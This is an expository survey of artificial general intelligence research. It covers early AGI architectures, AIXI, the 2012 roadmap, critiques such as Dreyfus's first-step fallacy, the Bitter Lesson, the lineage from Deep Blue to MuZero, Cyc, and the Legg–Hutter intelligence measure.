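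In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), the editors also argued against the term "human-level intelligence". People are much better at some tasks than others, so it is hard to say what human level would mean for a machine that works quite differently from a brain. They described AGI loosely as AI with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control, which can solve complex problems in a variety of contexts and learn to solve problems it didn't know about when it was created. Most later definitions leave out self-understanding. Goertzel has also conceded that "general" is misleading if taken literally, because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than others.

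### The research programme

Goertzel and Pennachin defined the field by its explicit aim of engineering general intelligence in the short term. This aim set AGI researchers apart from builders of narrow AI and from theorists who studied intelligence without trying to build it. Goertzel and Pennachin thought a component designed to work alone would often be very different from the same component designed as part of a whole mind. They acknowledged that none of the approaches in the book had been "terribly successful" and that some existed only as designs.

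Many of the designs were cognitive architectures, which are arrangements of memory, reasoning and learning meant to stay the same while the tasks change. The best-known earlier example was SOAR, in which Newell tried to explain all of cognition as problem solving. By 2007 the editors thought it had become a narrower system, useful for testing psychological theories on limited problems. Cyc, a project that began in 1984, employed trained staff to type in common-sense knowledge as logical statements. The editors thought such knowledge might help a future AGI but covered only a small part of what a mind needs.

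The newer architectures in the book included Pei Wang's NARS, which reasons under uncertainty using a logic Wang invented in place of probability theory. The editors' own system, Novamente, combined probabilistic inference, evolutionary learning and language processing, and they also used it to find patterns in biological data. In *Essentials of general intelligence*, another contributor, Peter Voss, described the aim of such designs as a system that can acquire a virtually unlimited range of new abilities, unlike a speech recogniser, which has one specialised ability.

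Hugo de Garis wanted to build a brain from evolved parts. His CAM-Brain Machine used 72 reprogrammable chips to grow small neural circuits in a three-dimensional grid of cells. The machine started with about 100 random circuits, measured how closely each one's output matched a target, discarded the worst and made altered copies of the best. After several hundred generations, which took a few seconds, it saved the best one and began on the next circuit. Human "brain architects" would decide what each circuit should do and how to connect up to 64,000 of them into a brain for a robot kitten.

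De Garis had just begun testing single circuits when his laboratory, Starlab in Brussels, went bankrupt in 2001. Starlab hadn't finished paying for the machine, so the manufacturer switched it off over the internet.

Jürgen Schmidhuber and Marcus Hutter worked from mathematics instead. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a program that rewrites any part of itself, including the part that does the rewriting, once it has proved that the change will help. Hutter's AIXI is a definition of an ideal agent. It treats the world as an unknown computer program q that takes in the agent's actions and gives back observations and rewards. The agent considers every program that fits its experience so far, and gives a program of length ℓ(q) bits the weight 2^−ℓ(q). It then follows the plan π that maximises

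V(π) = Σ 2^−ℓ(q) × R(q, π),

where R(q, π) is the total future reward the plan would earn if q were the true world. A program that is ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight, so the agent favours simple explanations but never completely rules out a complicated one that fits. The plan may depend on what the agent observes along the way, so exploring can be worthwhile if it helps to show which program is correct.

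No computer can run AIXI, because the sum covers infinitely many programs and no general method can tell which of them will finish. Hutter also described a version with limits on time and program length. Goertzel and Pennachin valued AIXI mainly as a precise statement of the goal, and Legg and Hutter later used the same weighting to define a measure of intelligence. But a theory that assumes unlimited computing power leaves out the hard part of the engineering, deciding what to ignore. Lighthill had complained about this problem, the combinatorial explosion, in 1973.

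### The roadmap of 2012

The researchers needed a way to compare so many designs. In October 2009 a group met at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville to draw up a plan. Twelve of them, with Sam Adams as lead author, later published the results as *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012). They adopted as their goal Nilsson's idea of a teachable system that can learn any of the thousands of jobs people do.

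Adams and colleagues illustrated what was lacking with Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM would have had to reprogram much of Watson to move it into insurance or call-centre work. They compared this to performing brain surgery on a person every time the person starts a new kind of task. They adapted a list of twelve requirements from the researchers John Laird and Robert Wray, and put first the requirement that new tasks must not require anyone to reprogram the system. The system could still change its own structure, even drastically.

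They couldn't agree on a starting point for the road, because each approach to AGI began somewhere different. They settled on the development of a human child. One side of their map had Jean Piaget's stages, from a baby's grasping and crawling to an adolescent's reasoning about hypothetical events. The other side came from Lev Vygotsky, who emphasised what children learn from other people and from the tools of their culture. They then placed test scenarios on the map:

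| Scenario | What the system has to do |
|---|---|
| General video-game learning | Learn many different games, including unfamiliar ones, from the picture, sound and score |
| Preschool | Show the abilities of a young child, as a robot or in a virtual world |
| Reading | Work through the school reading curriculum and pass the children's tests |
| Story and scene comprehension | Turn a story into a film sequence, or describe a film in words |
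| School | Join a real high-school class through an avatar and keep up with the work |
| Wozniak test | Enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee |

Adams and colleagues count seven scenarios, apparently because they count the robot and virtual preschools separately. The last is named after Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, who doubted that a robot would ever be able to make coffee in an unfamiliar house. The robot would have to knock, explain why it had come, find the kitchen and work an unfamiliar coffee machine. It could ask the householder questions but get no physical help.

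Each scenario would contain tasks that test particular abilities. In one preschool task, Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam watches. Sam leaves, and Ben moves the ball to a blue box. When Sam comes back, the system has to say where Sam thinks the ball is. The correct answer is the red box, so a system that tracks only the ball will fail.

One obvious way to cheat was to write a separate program for every task and add a switch to choose between them. Adams and colleagues admitted that a long list of tasks encourages this, and recommended broad families of tasks instead of specific ones. They also pointed out that many of the tasks involve learning, so even the programs behind the switch would have to learn. They didn't rule out that the human mind is itself a big switch of this kind.

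They had no common definition of general intelligence, and thought their lists of abilities and requirements were probably neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Researchers in robotics and deep learning expected a system to master perception and movement before language, while those who favoured logic usually began with language and reasoning. Some in the field held that a machine could become intelligent only through a body as rich as a human one. To accommodate these views, Adams and colleagues left the order of the abilities open, and in some scenarios let simplified inputs or human helpers replace sight and movement.

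For the same reason, they were wary of competitions. They thought the lack of a common framework was the greatest obstacle to progress, but a contest would require choosing which tasks come first, and that would favour some approaches over others. This is true, but DARPA's speech recognition contests had been useful because one approach could lose. They left shared data and scoring rules out of the roadmap, to be added later.

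Their proposed measure of progress was very rough. A system that did well on tasks covering half of the abilities, in several scenarios, would count as very substantial progress, and one that covered 90% would be close to artificial general intelligence. This assumes that the abilities are about equally difficult. If the last 10% includes forming new concepts or understanding other people, it could take longer than the first 90%.

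### An outsider field

People who worked on AGI in these years remember it as embarrassing. *Artificial General Intelligence or AGI* (2024) quotes Legg's recollection, from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, that around 2007 anyone who talked about general AI seemed "at best eccentric" and at worst deluded. Goertzel and Pennachin wrote that the work had "a bit of a bad reputation", as if it were like building a perpetual motion machine. They replied that the laws of physics rule out perpetual motion but, as far as anyone knows, allow AGI. That is a fair answer to someone who thinks AGI is impossible, but many sceptics probably thought only that it was too early to try. Goertzel and Pennachin could offer them little beyond designs and early prototypes.

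Other critics objected that the aim was too vague. In *What is AGI?* (2013), MIRI called this one of the most common objections it heard, and replied that people had done useful work on numbers and self-driving cars before anyone defined them precisely. But engineers could at least see whether a self-driving car stayed on the road, while AGI researchers couldn't agree on what would count as progress, as the roadmap shows.

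Past failures discouraged efforts to build artificial general intelligence. In the 1980s, the Japanese government's Fifth Generation project tried to build advanced AI on a grand scale and disappointed its supporters. Many researchers concluded that such all-embracing projects were a bad idea. Goertzel and Pennachin disagreed. They thought the project had failed because it was not based on a theory of how the mind works. Pat Hayes and Ken Ford rejected human-level AI as a goal altogether, partly because machines already outperformed people in many areas.

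AGI researchers' associations didn't help the field's reputation either. Goertzel was also director of research at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), which was concerned with the prospect of machines that improve themselves faster and faster. Nilsson noted that this idea had provoked "much derision". De Garis ended his chapter on the robot kitten by predicting a war, with billions of deaths, between people who want to build godlike machines and people who want to stop them. That prediction would probably have put sceptical computer scientists off reading the rest of the book, including Hutter's equations.

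So the researchers set up their own institutions. Goertzel chaired the Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute, and according to web3.lu, he, Pei Wang and two others organised its first event fifty years after the Dartmouth workshop. A regular conference series followed. Researchers could use these meetings to present whole designs for a mind, which conferences that expected record scores would probably have rejected. The meetings also reduced AGI researchers' contact with specialists who might have found their mistakes.

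Some people with the same aim avoided the term "AGI". Laird and Pat Langley held two workshops in 2008 and 2009 on how to evaluate "human-level AI", and Nilsson continued to use that term too. The roadmap lists deep learning among the approaches to AGI, but the best-known advocates of deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, did not help write it.

AGI research and mainstream AI still overlapped more than one would expect from the stigma. Schmidhuber, who contributed two chapters to the 2007 book, had co-invented the LSTM. Another contributor, Łukasz Kaiser, wrote about searching for programs as a path to AGI and co-invented the transformer ten years later. Legg took his doctorate in Lugano under Hutter and then moved to London to study neuroscience.

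In 2010 Legg founded DeepMind there with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Its stated aim was to build general intelligence. Private investors funded it, and some of them already took the idea of superintelligent machines seriously. Researchers who had fitted AGI around other jobs, or kept quiet about it, could now work on it full time for a salary. DeepMind used neural networks and tested them on games, so its researchers could publish results that mainstream AI researchers respected. In 2014 Google bought the company for a reported £400 million.

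## Does progress on narrow tasks add up to general intelligence?

DeepMind's founders wanted general intelligence, but much of their early work was on video games and Go. That strategy makes sense only if progress on a narrow task helps with something wider than the task. Researchers who take the incremental approach have often assumed that it does. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

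1. General intelligence consists of many abilities, such as seeing, planning and using language.
2. Researchers can improve each ability separately.
3. Engineers can combine the improved abilities into one system.
4. Therefore, work on separate tasks leads to general intelligence.

It is hard to deny that general intelligence consists of abilities, if "ability" is defined broadly enough. But one of them has to be learning to do unfamiliar tasks, because AGI by definition can do things it wasn't built for. That ability doesn't look like a narrow task, and a machine with all the others but not this one would still be only a large collection of narrow programs.

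The best-supported claim is that researchers can improve abilities separately. Different teams made chess programs, speech recognisers and cheque readers much better, mostly without relying on one another's work. But this approach may not bring each ability to human level, because the final improvements in one may depend on the others.

For decades there was very little evidence that anyone could combine programs built for narrow tasks into a more general one. Minsky admitted in 1968 that each of the early programs worked only on its speciality and that "there was no way to combine two different problem-solvers." A computer running both DENDRAL and a chess engine could only identify molecules and play chess. A combined system would also need a way to decide which ability to use on a new problem. If that decision takes general intelligence, the argument that narrow abilities add up to general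 intelligence assumes what it was supposed to explain.

### The first-step fallacy

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation, complained in the 1960s that when AI researchers got a computer to do something for the first time, they believed only technical work remained. He thought that getting the computer to do it well was a much larger step than getting it to do it at all.

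Programs with a dictionary and some grammar could soon produce rough translations, but in 1960 Bar-Hillel gave an example that he thought no such program could handle. A boy looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." Readers know that this pen is a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. To translate the sentence into a language with different words for the two kinds of pen, a translator needs to know roughly how big things are, and neither a dictionary nor a grammar contains that.

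The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took the complaint further in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He thought Bar-Hillel was too generous in saying that researchers had underestimated the distance to their goal. Dreyfus argued that researchers can call something a first step only if they have reason to believe that more steps of the same sort would eventually reach the goal. Two AI researchers had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal", and Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the moon. Climbing does bring the man closer to the moon, but he can't get past the top of the tree without an entirely different technique.

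One of Dreyfus's many examples was Herbert Gelernter's 1959 program, which proved theorems in school geometry. In 1960 Gelernter wrote that hardly any expert would still deny that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but Dreyfus found no further progress. Another example was Daniel Bobrow's STUDENT, which solved algebra problems stated in English. Minsky wrote that it "understands English". The program looked for words like "times" and "equals" and turned the text between them into variables, so it read "the number of times I went to the movies" as "the number of" multiplied by "I went to the movies". This method worked because almost every sentence in an algebra problem describes an equation, which is not true of English in general.

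Early success on an easy version of a problem does not show that the same method will solve the hard version. Assuming that it does is the first-step fallacy. Pointing out the fallacy does not show that the method will fail, so Dreyfus needed a separate argument for that. He argued that people rely on forms of thinking that programs cannot reproduce by working through explicit alternatives. The chess program MacHack once spent fifteen minutes on a difficult position and considered 26,000 alternatives, while a human player considers 100 or perhaps 200. Dreyfus concluded that human players use a sense of the whole position to "zero in" on a promising part of the board before they start counting out moves.

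Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) had already answered an earlier version of this argument. Papert pointed out that being unable to imagine an algorithm for something doesn't show that none exists. He was right about chess: MacHack beat Dreyfus in 1967, and thirty years later Deep Blue beat the world champion, largely by searching through moves faster. Dreyfus was more accurate about the need for new techniques. Much of the later progress in recognising speech, handwriting and images came from neural networks, which have little in common with the programs he attacked. He saw no interesting results from the networks of his day, but he wrote in an endnote that he could not rule out that a sufficiently complex one could learn.

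Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) lists four fallacies behind overconfident predictions. The first is the same mistake, the belief that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. People had described Deep Blue, IBM's quiz program Watson and the language model GPT-3 as first steps towards something more general. Mitchell quotes Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, whose version of the tree image has a monkey climbing the tree. Like Dreyfus, she thinks the obstacle is common sense, by which she means extensive knowledge about the world and the ability to use it to recognise situations, make predictions and act.

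Her first two examples, Deep Blue and Watson, hold up well. Nigel Shadbolt's *From So Simple a Beginning* (2022) describes how hard it was to transfer the work on Deep Blue to any other task, and how IBM tried to turn Watson into a physician but ended up with assistants for routine jobs. GPT-3 is now a weaker example of a false first step, because its successors use much the same basic design and can do far more. Large language models are now the strongest test of her argument.

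### Brittleness and AI-complete problems

Narrow programs often fail in strange ways when conditions change, which researchers call brittleness. Expert systems were brittle because nobody had written down what every specialist takes for granted. Neural networks can be brittle because of what Mitchell calls shortcut learning, in which the network finds a statistical pattern that gives the right answers on the training data but has little to do with the concept it is supposed to learn. One network for self-driving cars classified a stop sign with some pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, though a person would know from the red color alone that it was not one.

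KataGo, an open-source Go program built along the lines of AlphaZero, is far stronger than any professional. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, beat it in 14 out of 15 games. Another program had searched for KataGo's weaknesses and found that it often failed to respond when an opponent slowly surrounded one of its large groups of stones, a danger that a fairly ordinary human player would have seen.

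Brittle systems are harder to combine because each part gets inputs from the others, and those inputs may differ from anything its makers tested it on. A vision program that is 99% accurate on photographs could do much worse on a robot that a planning program sends to places people rarely photograph.

The idea of AI-complete problems goes further and denies that some abilities are separable at all. The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with the NP-complete problems of complexity theory, any one of which would give an efficient solution to a huge class of others. Erik Mueller expressed the idea in a dissertation in 1987: if researchers could solve any one problem in AI, they could solve all the rest. Roman Yampolskiy later tried to make it precise. Let A be the set of problems that people can solve. A problem C is AI-complete if

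- C is in A, and
- an efficient (polynomial-time) algorithm can convert every problem in A into a case of C.

A machine that solved C could solve everything in A with little extra work. Yampolskiy suggested the Turing test as a candidate for C. In that test, a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, and the judge can pose almost any problem as a question. Others suggested translation because, as Bar-Hillel's box example shows, a perfect translator may need to know about anything a sentence could describe.

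Unlike NP-completeness, though, AI-completeness is a conjecture. Proving it would require exact statements of problems such as understanding a story, which nobody has. There is also some evidence against it. Researchers once considered computer vision, translation and driving AI-complete, but programs that only labeled photographs or only translated became very good at those tasks, and driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities. A defender can answer that the hardest versions, such as translating a novel full of puns, are still AI-complete. That may be true, but if defenders choose a harder version each time a narrow program succeeds, no success can count against the conjecture.

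If AI-complete problems exist, the incremental argument's premise that researchers can improve every ability separately, at least up to human level, is false. But a team that kept working on one such problem until it was completely solved would have built a general intelligence, so the argument's conclusion could still be true.

### How the parts might combine

Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) gives a detailed account of how simple parts could make up a mind. It describes the mind as a society of "agents", each of which does something so simple that it needs no intelligence. When a child builds a tower of blocks, an agent called Builder activates Add, which activates Find, Get and Put, and these activate agents for seeing, grasping and moving, without any of the agents having a concept of a tower.

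Minsky's simple agents resemble the "collections of dumb specialists" that he complained about elsewhere, except that some of his agents manage others. Young children who watch someone pour water from a short, wide jar into a tall, thin one usually say that there is now more water. Minsky supposed that such a child has one agent that compares heights, another that compares widths and another that remembers that nobody added any water, but that the height agent always overrides the others. An older child has gained a manager for the agents that judge appearances. When height and width point to different answers, the manager gives no clear answer, and the child relies on the memory that no water was added. Minsky called the general idea Papert's Principle. It holds that some of the most important steps in mental growth come from new ways of organising skills the child already has.

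Minsky's account therefore assumes that parts combine through more parts of the same sort. If he was right, choosing between abilities doesn't require general intelligence, and the incremental argument isn't circular. But he was explaining behaviour that psychologists had already observed, and he never built a program in which managers developed on their own and made the whole more capable. His book makes the third premise more plausible but gives little evidence for it.

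Brooks thought researchers had divided intelligence in the wrong way. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he objected to projects in which one team works on vision, another on planning and a third on movement. Each team has to guess what the others will supply and can choose guesses that make its own job easy. For example, the planning team can assume it will receive a perfect list of the objects in a room, which leaves out most of the problem.

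His alternative was to build a complete creature that does something simple in the real world, test it thoroughly and then add to it. One of his first robots had a layer of control that kept it from bumping into things. A second layer made it wander, and a third made it head for distant places. Each layer connected sensors to motors, and higher layers could override lower ones, which kept running. Shadbolt recounts how other researchers built artificial crickets and imitated the way desert ants navigate by polarised light.

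This approach avoids the problem of combining finished parts, because the creature is whole from the beginning. Evolution took more than three billion years to get from single cells to insects and other animals that move and react well, but only a few million to get from apes to humans. Brooks inferred that reasoning and language are fairly simple once perception and movement are in place, so he expected simple creatures to lead to human intelligence.

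This inference is weak because evolution had no goal, and the time it took to produce an ability doesn't necessarily measure how hard that ability is to engineer. Programs without bodies now hold conversations and prove theorems, while robots still struggle with housework, so reasoning doesn't seem to have depended on solving movement first. After his insect-like robots, Brooks built Cog, a humanoid robot that he hoped would develop somewhat as an infant does. Cog never came close to a child's abilities, and Dreyfus, who had liked the earlier robots, considered it another example of the first-step fallacy.

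In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that a growing collection of AI services could together do whatever an AGI would do, without forming a single mind. Each service would do a bounded job, such as translating a document, designing a circuit or checking software. Other services would route requests and combine the results. When no existing service could do a job, a service for developing AI systems would build one. Drexler also thought this was a safer aim, because no single system would have general abilities and goals of its own.

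To handle unfamiliar tasks, Drexler's proposal depends on a service that develops other services. He assumes that AI development is itself a collection of tasks that engineers can automate bit by bit. If they can't, people will still have to develop the services for unfamiliar tasks. A critic can say that if Drexler is right, a system able to produce competence at any task on request is already an AGI under another name. Drexler would largely accept this for the services taken together, so the disagreement is more about how the system is organised than what it can do.

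He also assumes that people can divide work into jobs with clear inputs and outputs. Suppose a project passes through 20 services in a row, and each does its part correctly 95% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody catches them, the whole project succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 99% per service, it is about 82%. It is encouraging that companies manage long chains of specialists, but those specialists are people, who can notice when something looks wrong. An accountant who receives an implausibly large invoice will probably call someone to check it. A narrow service would need that kind of judgement built in, or another service would need to check for the mistake.

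### The bitter lesson

Both sides of this dispute tend to assume that someone has to work out what the parts of intelligence are. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), a founder of reinforcement learning, argued that this is usually wasted effort. He concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that use more computation far outperform methods that rely on human knowledge of the task.

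In "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton describes a recurring pattern. Researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which satisfies them and helps at first. Improvement then levels off, and the breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that uses much more computing power for search or learning. Deep Blue succeeded at chess through massive search, and Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from self-play. Statistical models won out in speech recognition, and in computer vision neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features.

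The reason is a difference in time scales. If computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, it slightly more than doubles over a two-year project. A researcher who needs a result in that time will benefit from building in some knowledge of chess. Over twenty years, computing power per dollar grows more than 3,000-fold, and a method that can use all the added power will overtake one that can't.

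Sutton's position fits neither approach. All four of his examples are narrow tasks, so work on narrow tasks can be a good way to find out which methods are general. But he argues that researchers end up discarding the hand-built abilities that supporters of the incremental approach want to collect and combine. He is equally critical of designing a mind from a theory of its parts. He thinks the contents of minds are endlessly complex, and that researchers should build in only the methods for discovering them.

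Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human ingenuity had moved elsewhere. The networks that label images are convolutional, which means their designers built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. People also choose the network's structure, work out how to train it and label millions of examples. Brooks called leaving all this out "sleight of hand". He wanted researchers to count everything a solution requires, including electricity. A self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, while a human brain uses about 20.

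Some of this has dated. From 2020 onwards, networks without built-in convolution matched or beat convolutional ones when trained on enough images, as Sutton would have predicted. Brooks's point about data has held up better. Anna Rogers (2026) calls it a "human knowledge loophole", and quotes Sutton as saying in 2025 that language models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience instead of from people, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

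Another objection, raised in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025), is that the strongest chess program, Stockfish, runs on an ordinary computer and for most of its history relied on evaluation rules that people had written and tuned. Stockfish's later development supports Sutton, though. Its developers added a small neural network in 2020, trained it partly on data from an open-source imitation of AlphaZero, and removed the last of the hand-written evaluation in 2023. Part of the objection remains, because Stockfish wins by using computation efficiently. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel allows for this in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, where he takes the lesson to favour the techniques that use computing power most effectively and scalably, not simply those that use the most.

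Sutton's evidence shows that general methods do best on narrow tasks once enough computing power is available, but it doesn't show that the same methods, with still more computing power, would produce a system that is good at everything.

### From Deep Blue to MuZero

Game-playing programs are the best-documented case of narrow progress leading to something more general. Deep Blue used chips that IBM had designed for chess to examine 100 to 200 million positions a second, and it scored each position with a formula based on thousands of features, such as the safety of the king. None of this was much use for Go. A Go player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody knew how to write a good formula for judging who is ahead.

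DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used neural networks for both problems. One network, first trained on 30 million positions from games between strong human players, suggested promising moves. Another estimated the chance of winning. The program then looked ahead only along the more promising lines, a fair imitation of the "zeroing in" that Dreyfus thought programs couldn't do. Researchers had originally developed this type of network for image recognition. The machine that beat Lee was also about a million times as fast as Deep Blue, by Shadbolt's estimate.

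Each of the later programs needed less help from people:

| Step | What carried over | What DeepMind left out or replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue to AlphaGo | The idea of looking ahead through possible moves | Chess chips, hand-written scoring formula, exhaustive search |
| AlphaGo to AlphaZero | Neural networks that guide the search, learning from self-play | Human games, hand-designed descriptions of Go positions |
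| AlphaZero to MuZero | Almost the whole learning procedure | The rules of the game as a basis for looking ahead |

AlphaZero needed the rules of a game to work out what position would follow a move. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learned its own model of the game. The model predicted only what MuZero needed for planning: the reward, the best next move and the likely final result. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and set records on a collection of 57 Atari video games without being given their rules.

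The method became steadily more general, but the skills did not carry over, since each network still played only one game. Nobody combined Deep Blue's skill at chess with AlphaGo's skill at Go. This supports the incrementalist's conclusion more than the premises. Work on a narrow task did lead to something wider, but through the discovery of a better way to learn, not through the combination of improved abilities described in the premise.

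It is also unclear how far the method extends, because it relies on automatic scoring and unlimited practice, which games provide and most jobs do not. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in training, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years. The method has worked outside games where similar conditions hold. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which applies AlphaZero's approach to mathematics and uses software to check its proofs, solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

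### Cyc

Cyc, the hand-typed store of common-sense knowledge, is a purer test of whether intelligence comes from accumulation. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, thought that expert systems were brittle because they had no common sense. His staff wrote down facts so obvious that nobody bothers to state them, such as that people stop buying things after they die. Lenat hoped that Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to read ordinary text and learn the rest by itself.

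Ross Quillian had the same hope in the 1960s, before Cyc. He wanted to encode a few word meanings by hand and let his program work out others from their definitions. Dreyfus reports that Quillian gave up after two years with 50 or 60 words. Minsky estimated at the time that great intelligence would need about a million facts, and warned that existing programs would "bog down inexorably" as their stores of information grew.

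By the time Lenat died in 2023, Cyc had tens of millions of statements, far more than Minsky's figure, and had taken well over a thousand person-years. It had not begun to educate itself by reading in the way Lenat had hoped. Cyc supports the premise that people can improve a system piece by piece, in that adding facts was never the difficulty. Using the facts together was harder. A statement that is true in one setting can be false in another (there are vampires in *Dracula* but not in Transylvania), so the staff divided the knowledge into thousands of separate contexts. General logical reasoning over so many statements was too slow, so they also wrote more than a thousand special-purpose reasoning modules by hand, which helped speed it up.

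Cyc has had paying customers, and the Cleveland Clinic used it to help researchers search patient records. Cyc's owners published few results on shared tests, so outsiders can't say exactly how much common sense it acquired. Lenat's supporters can also argue that the project was small for its aim, and that Cyc was close to the point where it could teach itself. But Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus criticised this reasoning, and after four decades the supporters needed some evidence that the point existed.

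Cyc counts most heavily against the premise that improved parts can be combined, at least when the parts are hand-written statements combined by logic. It is weaker evidence about systems that learn, because a program that learns its facts also learns something about when to use them. Cyc's failure is also hard to blame on narrow ambitions, since Lenat was aiming at general intelligence from the start, though by an incremental method.

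## How each side defines and measures success

Researchers who take the incremental approach choose a task and measure how well their systems do it, so they usually know whether they have made progress. Anyone could tell how well Deep Blue played chess, for example. Researchers who aim at general intelligence first have to decide what to measure. With Cyc, outsiders could never tell how much common sense the system had.

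### Tasks and abilities

*AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) distinguishes between evaluating tasks and evaluating abilities. A task is a particular job, such as translating technical documents. An ability is a property of the system that helps it with many tasks, including ones nobody has given it yet. Spatial ability, for example, is necessary for driving but not sufficient. Hernández-Orallo recommends testing specialised systems on their tasks and general systems on their abilities. Tasks and abilities are easy to confuse. Programs in planning competitions are good at planning when given a planning problem, but they can't tell which problems call for a plan, so researchers have to decide for them.

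In 1958, Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote, in a passage that MIRI quotes, that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They added that there might be a trick to chess comparable to the wheel, which works very well for movement without resembling a leg, but they saw no sign of one. Deep Blue's fast search turned out to be something like such a trick. As Hernández-Orallo points out in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, programs took another twenty years to reach human level at Go, so a superhuman score at one board game was poor evidence of ability even at another board game.

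François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) explains why people expected more from chess. Nobody is born knowing how to play, so a person who plays well must have learned, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn other difficult things. This inference fails for a machine because a programmer may have written the skill into it, in which case the score is evidence of the programmer's intelligence. Chollet accepts task scores when the task is all that anyone wants from the system, as with a cheque reader. But he argues that a task can demonstrate intelligence only if the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range.

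Intelligence tests have the same weakness. In 2003 the researchers Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program of fewer than 1,000 lines that recognised common types of IQ question and used a separate routine for each. According to Hernández-Orallo, it averaged about 96 on twelve tests, close to the human average of 100, although its scores ranged from 59 to 112.5. Psychologists can infer something about a person's general reasoning from a few number series because people who are good at number series tend to be good at many other things. That correlation need not hold for programs. This one could only answer IQ questions, and its makers said it was not intelligent.

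People who depend on a system outside controlled conditions also need to know how it copes with change. *Just aware enough* (2026) warns that a focus on tasks can leave them with a list of isolated successes. Testing abilities instead requires a list of abilities, and Hernández-Orallo and a colleague drew up one with 14, including navigation, planning and understanding other people's beliefs. They counted two abilities as separate if a system could conceivably master one and fail at the other.

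Combining the results is harder. Nobody can sensibly average 90% on ImageNet with 570 points at Pac-Man, Hernández-Orallo observes, and different systems usually hold the two records anyway. Even if all the scores were on one scale, someone would have to choose weights. Suppose a system π scores R(μ, π) on problem μ, and p(μ) is the weight of that problem. The average score is

Σ p(μ) × R(μ, π).

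A useful score for general ability has to count some problems more than others. According to a group of results called the no-free-lunch theorems, if every conceivable problem counted equally, no method would do better on average than any other, because a method that gains on some problems loses as much on others.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a way to choose the weights without listing abilities. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". As with AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, the agent acts and the environment returns an observation and a reward, here a number between 0 and 1. In one example, someone tosses two coins, and the agent gets a reward if it correctly guesses how many will come up heads. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the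 coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E.

- **π** is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** is an environment, which fixes the probability of each observation and reward.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
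- **V(μ, π)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- **K(μ)** is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the reference machine.
- **Υ(π)**, pronounced "upsilon", is the agent's universal intelligence.

As in AIXI, each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. This weighting is based on Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a more complicated formula gives the same four numbers and then 58. An intelligent agent has to make guesses like this, and Legg and Hutter chose the weights so that agents that prefer simple explanations do well on average.

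An intelligent guess can still turn out badly. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each one, "Yes or no?" For the first twelve, anyone who answers yes gets the note. A sensible person therefore says yes to the thirteenth, but this time the man shoots anyone who does. A dim player who never noticed the pattern might survive. They still call yes the intelligent answer, because it was the best bet on the evidence.

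Suppose only three environments exist, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits. A specialist gets a perfect score in the simplest and zero in the others. A generalist scores 0.6 in each.

| Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 bits | 0.25 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 bits | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Weighted total** | | **0.5** | **0.525** |

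The generalist wins narrowly. If it got 0.57 in each environment instead of 0.6, its total would be 0.499 and the specialist would win. A different specialist that was perfect only in the 3-bit environment would get 0.125. Deep Blue resembles this second specialist, because chess takes a fairly long program to describe and Deep Blue is useless at everything else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic agent that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, takes the best one 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random.

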